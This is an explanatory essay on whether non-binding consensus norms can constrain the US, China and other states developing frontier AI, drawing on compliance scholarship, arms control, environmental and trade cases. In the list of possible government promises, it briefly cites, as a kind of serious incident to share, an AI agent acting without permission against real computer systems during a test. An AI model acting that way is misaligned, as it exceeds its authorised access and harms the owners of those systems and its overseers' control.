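# Can non-binding consensus norms constrain states developing advanced AI?

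## What is a non-binding norm, and when does it constrain a state?

In September 2026, G20 ministers met in North Carolina and reached consensus on principles for governing emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence. The United States and China both backed the principles, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Their support did not legally bind either government.

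A non-binding norm, which lawyers also call soft law, is a rule or pledge that states adopt publicly without making it an obligation under international law. Most of what governments have agreed about advanced AI takes this form. The main exception is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is a treaty. So whether international agreement influences how states build the most capable AI systems depends mostly on whether promises without legal force change what states do. Scholars have argued about that for decades, partly at cross purposes. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that the field had not settled what soft law is.

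### Treaties, declarations, codes and guidelines

A treaty is an agreement by which states accept legal duties towards one another, but signing it is often not enough to create those duties. In the United States, an agreement enters into force only once any domestic legal steps are complete and the President has ratified it or formally consented in some other way (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

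In a political declaration, governments set out goals and say how they intend to act, without accepting a legal duty. Whether such commitments constrain states is disputed. Human Rights Watch (2019) wrote that they "shape state behavior", but it was campaigning for a declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. A code of conduct lists what participants should and should not do in one field, and governments may write it for themselves or for companies. Guidelines and recommendations are usually looser, closer to advice that each government adapts. Thürer (2009), in *Soft Law*, groups codes and recommendations with non-binding agreements, as commitments that are more than policy statements but less than law in the strict sense.

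An agreement's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. A 1974 United Nations convention on shipping cartels has "Code of Conduct" in its name and binds its parties. An agreement is binding if the states intended to create legal duties, and lawyers generally presume that they did when the agreement is important and nothing in it indicates otherwise. States that want to avoid this presumption therefore make their intent clear in the text. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on borders, security and human rights in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. The governments that agreed principles on forests in 1992 put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in the title.

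### Legal force, precision and delegation

A commitment's legal status doesn't settle how strict it is, though people often speak as if treaties were strict and everything else were talk. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties that can vary independently. Legal force, which the paper calls obligation, means that international law governs the commitment, so a state that breaks it answers under that law's rules and procedures. Precision means the wording makes clear what states must, may or may not do. Delegation means states have given a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, authority to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes about them.

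They then rated a range of arrangements as high or low on each property:

| Arrangement | Legal force | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
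| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The third and fourth rows show that a binding agreement can be vaguer than a non-binding one. The Vienna Convention is a treaty, but most of its commitments are general exhortations, and it set up no independent body to apply them. Agenda 21 has no legal force, yet it contains detailed norms on many subjects, and UN agencies, though weak, follow up on it. Many treaties are like the Vienna Convention. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach. Most arms control treaties also let a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

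Legal force gives an injured state more ways to respond to a breach. Under a treaty, it can make a legal claim, invoke whatever procedures the parties have accepted, and take proportionate countermeasures. Under a non-binding text, it can complain in public and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left open whether this difference matters much in practice when no strong third party is involved, but noted that states take great care in choosing between binding and non-binding texts, which suggests that governments think it matters.

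Precision matters more in commitments between states than in domestic law. Courts work out what a vague statute means, but there is usually no court to do this between states. Each government interprets its own promises, so a vague pledge permits roughly whatever that government says it permits. But a precise rule does not always constrain behavior. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing, while an instruction to "drive slowly" may get them down to 40.

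States almost never delegate rulings on non-binding norms to a court, but they sometimes delegate monitoring to a watchdog. The High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for example, has a formal mandate only for conflict prevention, but in practice has pressed governments to respect both binding and non-binding norms. A state can therefore face closer scrutiny over a political commitment than over a treaty.

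### What consensus does to a text

Consensus is a decision rule under which a text passes only if no participant objects. Unlike unanimity, it doesn't require participants to vote yes, but in practice both rules give every participant a veto.

Suppose five governments are negotiating a cut in some pollutant, and the largest cuts they would accept are 30, 25, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. A majority vote could pass a 20 per cent cut, but consensus would produce only 4 per cent unless the others paid the reluctant government, exempted it or went ahead without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that analysts often call this the "slowest boat" phenomenon. It affects treaties as well as soft law, because no state has to join a treaty against its will, so negotiators work by consensus or something near it. Negotiators sometimes set a high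 standard, but states then tend to hold off accepting it until they are ready to comply.

When negotiators disagree over words rather than a number, they broaden the wording until each government can read its own policy into it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that before the North Carolina meeting a White House official said Washington would press the other members to create no new AI oversight bodies. No such request appears in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), where ministers "aim to" apply existing sector rules "where appropriate". Outsiders cannot know which governments objected, if any, but a veto would be expected to broaden the wording in this way.

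When states adopt a norm by consensus, none of them can later say that the others imposed the text on it. The reluctant governments, whose conduct the norm is usually meant to influence, also take part. But a consensus text is likely to be shallow or vague, often both, which makes a good compliance record hard to interpret.

### Compliance, effect and depth

Suppose a state pledges to cut its emissions of a pollutant by 10 per cent over five years, and does so. Its industry was already modernising, so it would have cut them by 9 per cent without the pledge. The state has complied fully, because compliance means conduct that matches the rule, whatever the reason. The rule's effect is the difference between what the state did and what it would have done without the rule, which here is one percentage point.

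The third quantity is depth: how far an agreement asks states to depart from what they would have done without it. The definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Write *p* for the pledged cut, *a* for the actual cut and *b* for the cut the state would have made anyway. Then:

- the state complies if *a* ≥ *p*;
- depth is *p* − *b*, here 10 − 9 = 1 point;
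- effect is *a* − *b*, here 10 − 9 = 1 point.

Suppose a second state pledges a 30 per cent cut and achieves 12 per cent, when it would have cut nothing without the pledge. It has broken its promise, but the promise had twelve times the effect of the first state's.

Both patterns occur in practice. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at about what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas saved almost no whales. (Some of that compliance was false, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures.) Los Angeles, by contrast, has never reliably met federal limits on ozone smog, yet the number of days on which it exceeded them fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Other causes contributed, but few people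 would say that the Clean Air Act played no part.

Only *p* and *a* are on the public record, so *b* has to be estimated, and the resulting depth can depend almost entirely on the method. Downs and colleagues suggest two methods, which they admit are crude. One takes the situation when states signed as the baseline, and the other projects the trend from the years before. If the first state's emissions had been falling by 1.8 points a year, the trend gives *b* = 9 and a depth of one point. The signing-date method gives *b* = 0 and a depth of ten, so anyone who wants to make a pledge look ambitious will prefer it.

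### A test of constraint

High compliance is weak evidence that a norm constrains anyone, especially because states mostly join agreements they already meant to follow (the selection effect). A better test is whether the state changed its conduct, against its interest at the time, in a way that the norm explains better than other explanations do.

Requiring a change in behaviour rules out pledges that describe existing policy. A state that does what suits it needs no norm to explain its conduct, so the informative cases are those where keeping the promise went against its interest at the time. "Interest at the time" means interest as the government saw it before the norm had any influence, because otherwise the test would miss norms that work by changing a government's mind. In Europe's cooperation on acid rain, for example, a shared monitoring programme helped sceptical governments see the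 damage within their own borders. If a government then cuts emissions because it now wants to, the agreement still deserves credit, provided there is evidence in the records that the monitoring changed its view.

The hardest part of showing that a norm constrained a state is ruling out other explanations. After the Soviet economy collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped. States may also comply because they fear retaliation, because voters at home press them to, or because the promised conduct has become easier. The best way to separate these explanations is a natural experiment, in which the rule changes and little else does. Montana provided one in the 1990s when it replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists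 above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months, and many of the fastest were visitors from other states. The old limit had therefore been holding back a small group of drivers, which a count of speeding tickets could not have shown. Such clean experiments are rare in international politics, so analysts usually have to reconstruct what the state would have done without the norm, using the timing of its decisions, the behaviour of similar states and officials' written records.

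This is a strict test, and a norm can fail it and still be useful. Abbott and colleagues point to coordination standards, which states want to follow as long as they expect others to. A common format for reporting AI accidents might be one such standard. Governments would benefit from agreeing on it even though it would not constrain them.

### The states and the promises at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, most of which are built by American and Chinese companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold from Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As of July 2026, it counted France and Canada as boundary cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose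 models but, by outside estimates, fall below the threshold. A norm on frontier development therefore has to influence the American and Chinese governments above all, and each of them has to influence the companies that train most of the models.

Other states can still write rules for the models that reach them, but most of these rules are soft law too. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, including the European Union, were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

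The promises that governments have made or might make about frontier AI range from cheap to very expensive:

- sharing reports of serious incidents, such as an AI agent acting without permission against real computer systems during a test;
- assessing the risks of a model before its release and publishing the result;
- testing models for dangerous abilities, and letting outsiders do some of the testing;
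- banning particular uses, such as handing an AI system the decision to launch nuclear weapons;
- banning systems that have certain abilities, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose;
- limiting training itself, through a cap on computing power or a pause.

In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Depth increases towards the bottom of the list. A government whose companies already investigate their accidents gives up little by sharing a summary, so *b* is close to *p*. Under a cap on training, *b* is whatever the state would have built while trying to stay ahead of its rival, so nearly the whole promise is depth.

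## Do states comply because they are helped or because they fear punishment?

A demanding commitment burdens a government for as long as the government keeps it, so breaking it is always somewhat tempting. Scholars disagree about why governments so often comply anyway. The managerial school attributes most breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity or changed conditions, and considers transparency, dialogue and help the best response. The enforcement school argues that a demanding agreement lasts only if violators expect to lose more than they gain. Both schools developed their arguments in the 1990s with treaties in mind, but most of the mechanisms they describe don't need a treaty.

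### Why states might comply by default

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes did most to establish the managerial view. In *On Compliance* (1993), they conceded that nobody can prove that states generally keep their agreements. Lawyers often repeat the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations meet nearly all their obligations, but Chayes and Chayes knew of no evidence for it and doubted that anyone could collect any. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and it is unclear how to count that when measuring compliance. The claim that states keep their word only when it suits them is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore chose the assumption they thought more useful for improving compliance, which was that states generally tend to comply.

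"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives several reasons why it is plausible that states tend to comply with their commitments. Governments have few people to analyse policy and many decisions to make, so they don't reassess a commitment every time it comes up. Once a rule exists, following it is routine, and an official who wants to violate it outright has to win over colleagues who would rather leave the matter alone.

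States also consent to agreements, and often spend years shaping them. Before the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department drafted a position and cleared it with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several others. The agencies that the agreement would affect therefore had a say in the US position. Governments sometimes discover what their interests are during such talks.

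Finally, Chayes and Chayes thought that states feel obliged to obey rules they have accepted. If the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with a limited countermove. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have put all kinds of cooperation at risk.

### Breaches that nobody planned

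Chayes and Chayes thought that states rarely violated their commitments deliberately. They cited a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough for the United States to seriously consider breaking it. They attributed most other violations to ambiguity, limited capacity or the slowness of social and economic change.

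When a rule is ambiguous, one government may call an action lawful while another calls it cheating. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the time, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers formally volunteered to limit their sales. Washington imposed no quota, though the producers may well have expected one if they refused.

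Capacity matters most when a government promises something that other people have to do. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by deciding to, but a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent has to build a system to control emissions from power stations and drivers. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without help. Rich states have the same trouble. UN inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose export controls should have been among the strictest.

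The third cause is the time that compliance takes. START, the first US–Soviet treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, allowed seven years for the reductions, and the economic changes that other agreements call for can take longer. A state assessed early can therefore look like a violator when it is on its way to compliance.

Chayes and Chayes compared these causes of non-compliance to defences in court, since other governments often accept them as excuses. They also thought a regime does not need perfect compliance. For example, American police tolerate average motorway speeds about ten miles an hour above the limit, and arms control treaties survived long lists of alleged Soviet violations.

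Chayes and Chayes base their remedies on these causes of noncompliance. A trusted body should settle what an ambiguous rule means, and states that lack the money or expertise to comply should receive it. Transparency, meaning regular and open information about what each state is doing, should bring policy into line with the rules over time. In practice these remedies merge into what they call jawboning, in which other governments ask the suspected violator to explain itself, deal with each excuse in turn, and leave it to choose between conforming and open defiance.

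Their main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space. After years of argument, sometimes between the two countries' leaders, it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But Washington did not rely on persuasion alone, since it had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome.

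The school's objections to sanctions are partly practical. According to Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* (2002), Chayes and Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that states rarely use the authority when they have it, and that sanctions would probably fail anyway. Sanctions work best against weak and economically vulnerable states, and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. They can also set off rounds of retaliation that do more harm than the original breach. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studied pollution treaties, added that a state that retaliates by breaking the same rule hurts every member that has kept it. And if a government broke a rule because it lacked trained inspectors, a penalty will not provide them.

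### The orchestra that chose easier music

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally good and that states rarely punished one another. But they argued that this did not show punishment was unnecessary, and illustrated the point with a story about school orchestras.

A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and at fifteen in a neighbouring district that has cut nothing. She finds few in either place and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But an orchestra that has hardly rehearsed can avoid mistakes by playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can learn very little from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

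States seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so the agreements that exist are disproportionately easy to keep. Because of this selection effect, we would see a good compliance record whether or not enforcement matters.

Downs and colleagues took examples from arms control, where states could keep some agreements with little restraint. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building no new ones. The SALT II agreement of 1979 cut launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly the increase both sides were planning.

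Other arms agreements fit less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, and START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, without strong provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues admitted that deep agreements without much enforcement exist, but questioned whether these were really deep, since the baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that was about to vanish. That doubt is reasonable for START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less convincing for the missile treaty, which came four years earlier.

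### How much punishment a tariff cut needs

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to support their claim that deeper agreements need stronger punishment. Without an agreement, each state puts a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more if only the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other state does, cheating leaves a state better off in the short run, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

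The states can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Each keeps the bargain as long as the other does, and responds to a violation by abandoning it for a set number of periods. A government tempted to cheat then has to weigh a gain now against losses later, and its choice depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. With δ = 0.95, the value in the paper, a benefit worth 100 next period is worth 95 now, and one worth 100 two periods away is worth about 90. This corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent.

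Let *T* be the one-period gain from cheating and *L* the benefit that the agreement brings in each period, which the cheater forgoes during the punishment. A punishment lasting *n* periods deters cheating if

*T* ≤ *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

At δ = 0.95, a two-period punishment takes away 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85, periods' worth of the agreement's benefits, and a ten-period punishment takes away about 7.6. Because later losses are discounted more heavily, even a permanent punishment takes away only 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 periods' worth. This kind of threat therefore cannot protect an agreement if a state would gain more than that by cheating once.

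Deeper cuts run into that ceiling because *T* grows faster than *L*. In the payoff formula that Downs and colleagues use, the gain from cheating increases with the square of the cut, while the benefits of the agreement rise more slowly. A 5 per cent tariff cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, far short of the 100 per cent that free trade would require.

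The figure of 37.19 depends on the payoffs chosen, so it illustrates the argument and is not an estimate for any real trade agreement. In the model, a punishment need not match the offence or compensate the victim, as long as the violator loses at least what it gained. The results also depend heavily on how patient states are. At δ = 0.5 the bracket can never exceed 1, and much shallower agreements would fail. This matters for states that believe the next few years of AI development will be decisive.

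The model also assumes that the other side notices cheating after one period. If a cheater gains for four periods before the punishment starts, the ceiling at δ = 0.95 falls from 19 times the benefit of a period to about 4.4 times. So transparency, the managerial school's favourite remedy, also matters a great deal in the enforcement school's model. The model leaves out the possibility that the injured state might not carry out its threat, because abandoning the agreement hurts that state too.

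### Oil, trade and fish

Both schools draw on Mitchell's study of oil pollution at sea. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water, the seawater it carried for stability when empty. Captains far from shore could exceed the limit without being seen, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks, so that oil and ballast water never mixed. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was close to perfect.

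Chayes and Chayes attributed the success mainly to a rule that port authorities could check at a glance, adopted after the oil companies gave in to pressure from environmentalists. Downs and colleagues pointed to the power of ports to turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. Violations became easier to see and more heavily punished at the same time, so the case can't show which change caused the success. It does show that punishment need not fall on a state or wait for an international decision, because ports detained the ships and the owners paid.

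Trade fits the enforcement school better. Some GATT violations turned on unclear rules, but many came from governments that understood the rules and gave in to domestic industries. Few parties, even those responsible, blamed a misunderstanding when the European Community subsidised wheat flour. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, and Downs and colleagues thought these threats helped persuade other states to accept stronger procedures. Under the GATT, the losing state could block a ruling because rulings needed consensus. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. The negotiations that made this change also produced much deeper cuts in trade barriers.

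The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the warships of the great powers, was the most ambitious arms control agreement of its day and had the most compliance problems. Japan broke its limits systematically and often in secret. Neither unclear treaty terms nor an inability to comply explains ships built well over the permitted size. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

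Fishing agreements also went badly. Eleven international commissions set rules, but governments saw little point in restraining their own fleets when they expected others to cheat. Many of the offenders were developed states that could have monitored their catches if they had wanted to. A Mediterranean anti-pollution plan won consensus by leaving out any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

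Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counter-examples, so the cases can't establish how common deliberate cheating is. They do show that such cheating happens even when states are able to comply and the rules are clear, particularly where a government can gain a lot from it.

### Punishment without formal sanctions

One reply from the managerial school is Chayes and Chayes's argument that the likelihood of discovery deters a would-be violator even when nobody threatens sanctions, because it reduces the benefit the violator can expect. This is plausible where the benefit depends on secrecy. A hidden missile programme, for example, is worth less once a rival knows of it and can respond. But a tariff protects domestic firms, and illegally caught fish can be sold, whether or not anyone finds out. Downs and colleagues replied that detection matters because of the reaction it provokes, which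 they define as enforcement.

Another reply is that many agreements only set coordination standards, which no state is tempted to break because even one that wanted a different rule gains nothing by departing alone. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, agreed, and gave as examples the rules for bank transfers between countries, emergencies at sea and notification of nuclear accidents. He also accepted that most agreements need little enforcement and that states can often solve the problems that arise by working together.

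The third reply is that reputation, reciprocity and domestic politics give states reasons to comply even without a formal penalty. In 1989 the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species voted to ban the commercial ivory trade. Japan, a major importer, joined the ban even though the treaty allowed any member to opt out, which makes the case unusually relevant to voluntary norms. The head of Japan's environment agency said that this was to avoid isolation. The United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and other members had let it be known that they might reject Japan's offer to host their next meeting. It is impossible to say how much of Japan's decision was due to embarrassment and how much to the hint of sanctions.

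Downs would count all of this as enforcement. Political economists use the word for anything that offsets the gain from a violation, including a halted negotiation on another subject, a withheld loan or a reputation that keeps the violator out of later agreements. International lawyers usually mean the penalties written into an agreement or available under international law. Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions, but there is also a substantive disagreement over whether informal penalties grow fast enough to offset the larger gains from violation as agreements demand more of states.

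Fear of punishment may not be enough to make states comply. If an agreement produces clean air, nobody can shut a polluter out of the benefit, and each member's incentive to punish falls as membership grows. When evidence is poor, states may punish a violation that never took place and set off a cycle of retaliation. Waiting for stronger evidence avoids this but makes cheating easier. Domestic politics can also work against compliance. Campaign groups shame governments into keeping promises, but industries lobby them to break promises, and political leaders know that they will sometimes want to give in. Downs argues that governments therefore set the GATT's penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to let a leader protect an industry in a bad recession.

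He also questioned whether ambiguity and incapacity excuse noncompliance as fully as they seem to. If negotiators left a clause vague because they disagreed, nobody will be eager to clarify it later. Governments choose how much to spend on inspectors, and tend to spend more after a scandal. If states that fail to comply receive help, other states may conclude that they would benefit from failing too.

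The rarity of sanctions doesn't show whether states fear them, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Downs and his collaborators instead examined the enforcement provisions of fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provision beyond non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The correlation between the strength of enforcement and the depth of the agreement, measured as the change in behaviour since signing, was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This measure of depth includes changes that would have happened anyway and any that enforcement itself produced, so the correlation doesn't show which caused which. Later researchers addressed this problem with larger samples and statistical controls.

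### Does a soft start lead anywhere?

Many who accept that early agreements are shallow still defend them as a first step. Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, recommend nearly universal membership, vague initial commitments, near-unanimous decisions and no coercion. They hope that governments will learn more by taking part and come to want deeper cooperation. Most consensus norms roughly fit this description.

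The managerial school's best example is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was vague, but two years later, as scientists grew more certain of the damage, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. Downs credited much of this to prices. American chemical companies had responded to the evidence by developing substitutes, and then had good reason to lobby for a ban on the old products. Economists who studied the protocol concluded that it largely formalised reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. If they are right, the early talks helped governments agree on a common timetable but changed less than the sequence of agreements suggests.

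Downs also compared fourteen of the fifty environmental agreements that had the inclusive, soft design with seven that began with fewer members and stronger enforcement and admitted other states later. On his admittedly crude scale, the typical agreement among the seven was 53 per cent deeper, and the difference remained after allowing for the number of members. Nearly a third of the inclusive agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The seven expanded their membership by 308 per cent on average, so strong enforcement did not keep newcomers away.

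This is evidence against starting with everyone, but it comes from only twenty-one agreements. The selection effect also weakens it, because states that form small, strict clubs are usually the most willing to act and would probably have done more under any design. Downs thought small clubs make little sense where the agreement is worthless without the reluctant states, and gave the example of developing countries agreeing among themselves to ban missile defence research.

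### Rules that become routine

Neither threats nor help explain why an official follows a rule when nobody is checking. The American international lawyer Harold Koh offered an explanation in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). When governments, companies and campaign groups argue over a rule, someone has to decide what it means. That interpretation then enters domestic law, official procedures and political debate. After this process has repeated enough times, officials obey out of habit, because the rule has become part of how their own government works.

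The Reagan administration's missile defence programme shows that a rule that has become domestic routine can restrain a government and still do little to reassure its rival. The administration wanted a reading of the ABM Treaty that would allow it to test space-based defences fully, but Congress insisted on the traditional, stricter one. The Defense Department therefore set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and they sometimes relied on design limits that an outsider could not see. Washington would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

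In the early 1960s the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European rules in their own national courts, and that those rules override national law. Governments find it very hard to ignore their own judges. National courts can't enforce a non-binding norm in this way unless a government first writes it into legislation, regulations or contracts.

### Why the European Union uses both

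Tallberg argues that the two schools describe parts of a single system. The European Union (EU) gives its members money, extra time and guidance before any breach occurs. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects a breach, it first talks to the government informally to clear up misunderstandings. It then sends a formal notice, followed by a legal opinion, and finally refers the case to the Court of Justice. During this process it publishes the names of offenders. Since 1993 the Court has also been able to fine a state that ignores its judgment.

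Between 1978 and 2000 the European Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states. Only 38 per cent of those cases reached a legal opinion, and 11 per cent reached the European Court of Justice. These figures show how many disputes ended early, but they are a less reliable measure of how states behaved, because the Commission can more easily spot a missing law than a law that officials apply badly.

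Fines seem to have made a difference. Before they were available, governments ignored a growing number of judgments, some for many years. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed penalties of between 6,000 and 264,000 euros a day in 21 cases, and the government complied before it had to pay in all but one, which concerned Greek waste dumping in Crete. France settled one case over a judgment that was eleven years old. Tallberg had no comparison group, but it seems unlikely that governments became able to comply just as the fines arrived.

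He also found both kinds of cause behind the breaches. EU air pollution rules followed the German model, so Germany had nothing to change, while Spain faced heavy costs and refused to implement the rules, as the depth argument would predict. Finland's case was closer to what Chayes and Chayes describe. The semi-autonomous Åland Islands had to pass some of the laws themselves, and their delays led to 290 proceedings against Finland in 1996. After Helsinki found a workaround, the number fell to 44 in 1999.

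Under the ozone agreements, discussion and technical help resolved most compliance problems, but Russia persistently failed to meet its commitments until it was threatened with penalties. Research on other environmental agreements also found that sanctions are useful mainly as a last resort that makes negotiation more effective.

This may not extend far beyond Europe, as Tallberg acknowledges. The European Commission brings hundreds of cases a year, whereas member states almost never take one another to court because they fear retaliation and diplomatic awkwardness. Most international agreements and most non-binding norms depend on states to police one another. Where a norm has no independent body to raise complaints, breaches may go unchallenged even when everyone knows about them.

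### What each school predicts for a non-binding norm

Managerialists would say a norm can work without legal force. Officials still follow routines, and governments still tend to agree to terms they can live with, even though they feel no legal duty. Chayes and Chayes thought that the human rights provisions of the non-binding Helsinki Final Act had helped inspire the revolutions in Eastern Europe. In *The New Sovereignty* they added that it hardly matters whether a ruling in a dispute is legally binding, as long as the parties treat it as authoritative. On this view, states would follow a voluntary norm when its wording is clear, they report openly, and those that struggle to comply get help. Breaches would occur mostly where clauses are vague or governments are badly equipped, and would become rarer as states clarify the text and provide help.

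The enforcement school also treats legal force as secondary, because a treaty without penalties is no harder to break than a declaration. In its view, compliance depends on whether a state would gain more by cheating than it would lose as a result. States should nearly always comply with a shallow norm, which asks for little they would not do anyway, so the norm should have almost no effect. A deep norm should fail first where states gain most from cheating, including in rich and well-run states, unless others can retaliate in kind, withhold something the violator wants or damage a reputation it needs. Consensus makes formal penalties unlikely, since any government that expects to cheat can veto them, so enforcement has to rely almost entirely on these informal responses.

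If Tallberg is right, a norm backed only by reporting and discussion will quickly clear up misunderstandings but have little effect on governments that have decided not to comply. The managerial and enforcement accounts can be tested against each other in cases where the rule is clear, the government is able to follow it, and breaking it would bring a large gain. Managerialists would still expect most governments to comply then, while enforcement theorists would expect a breach unless someone could penalize it heavily.

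## Do binding agreements work better than non-binding ones?

Managerialists and enforcement theorists agree that legal force does not decide whether states keep their word. Testing this would require pairs of agreements that differ only in whether they are binding. Such pairs don't arise because governments choose the form of each agreement, partly according to how sure they are of keeping it. Simmons (2010) wrote in a review of the field, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, that almost all studies of how treaties influence states face this problem, and that the methods for dealing with it are "highly imperfect". Researchers have worked around it by comparing states that accepted a legal obligation with states that did not, pooling evaluations of many treaties, following a few environmental pledges closely, and running laboratory games.

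### An obligation that states accept when they are ready

The most careful debate concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) charter. Members that accept it may not restrict the current account, which in practice means they must let residents buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other everyday transactions with foreigners. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to ration it. The article suits researchers because members decide when to accept it and cannot formally withdraw, and the IMF neither directly rewards them for accepting nor punishes them for staying out.

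In 2000 Beth Simmons argued that governments accept the obligation in Article VIII of the IMF agreement not to restrict payments because they want to convince markets that their policy will last. Breaking a public legal promise would damage their reputation. Using yearly records for up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, she found that states that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, after allowing for measurable differences such as economic growth and the balance of payments.

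Using the same records, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) found that much of the improvement came before states signed. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and non-signatories did so in 76 per cent. But among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell about four years before signing from 70 to 31 per cent, which is close to the rate for signatories. The IMF's procedure accounts for much of this, because its officials first press a member to remove its restrictions and usually urge it to accept the obligation only once it has done so.

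The selection effect alone can produce a large gap in a comparison like this. Suppose fifty governments believe in open markets and restrict payments in one year out of five, while fifty others don't and restrict payments in four years out of five. If only the believers sign, signatories will restrict payments 60 percentage points less often than the rest, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Simmons controlled for what she could measure, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets.

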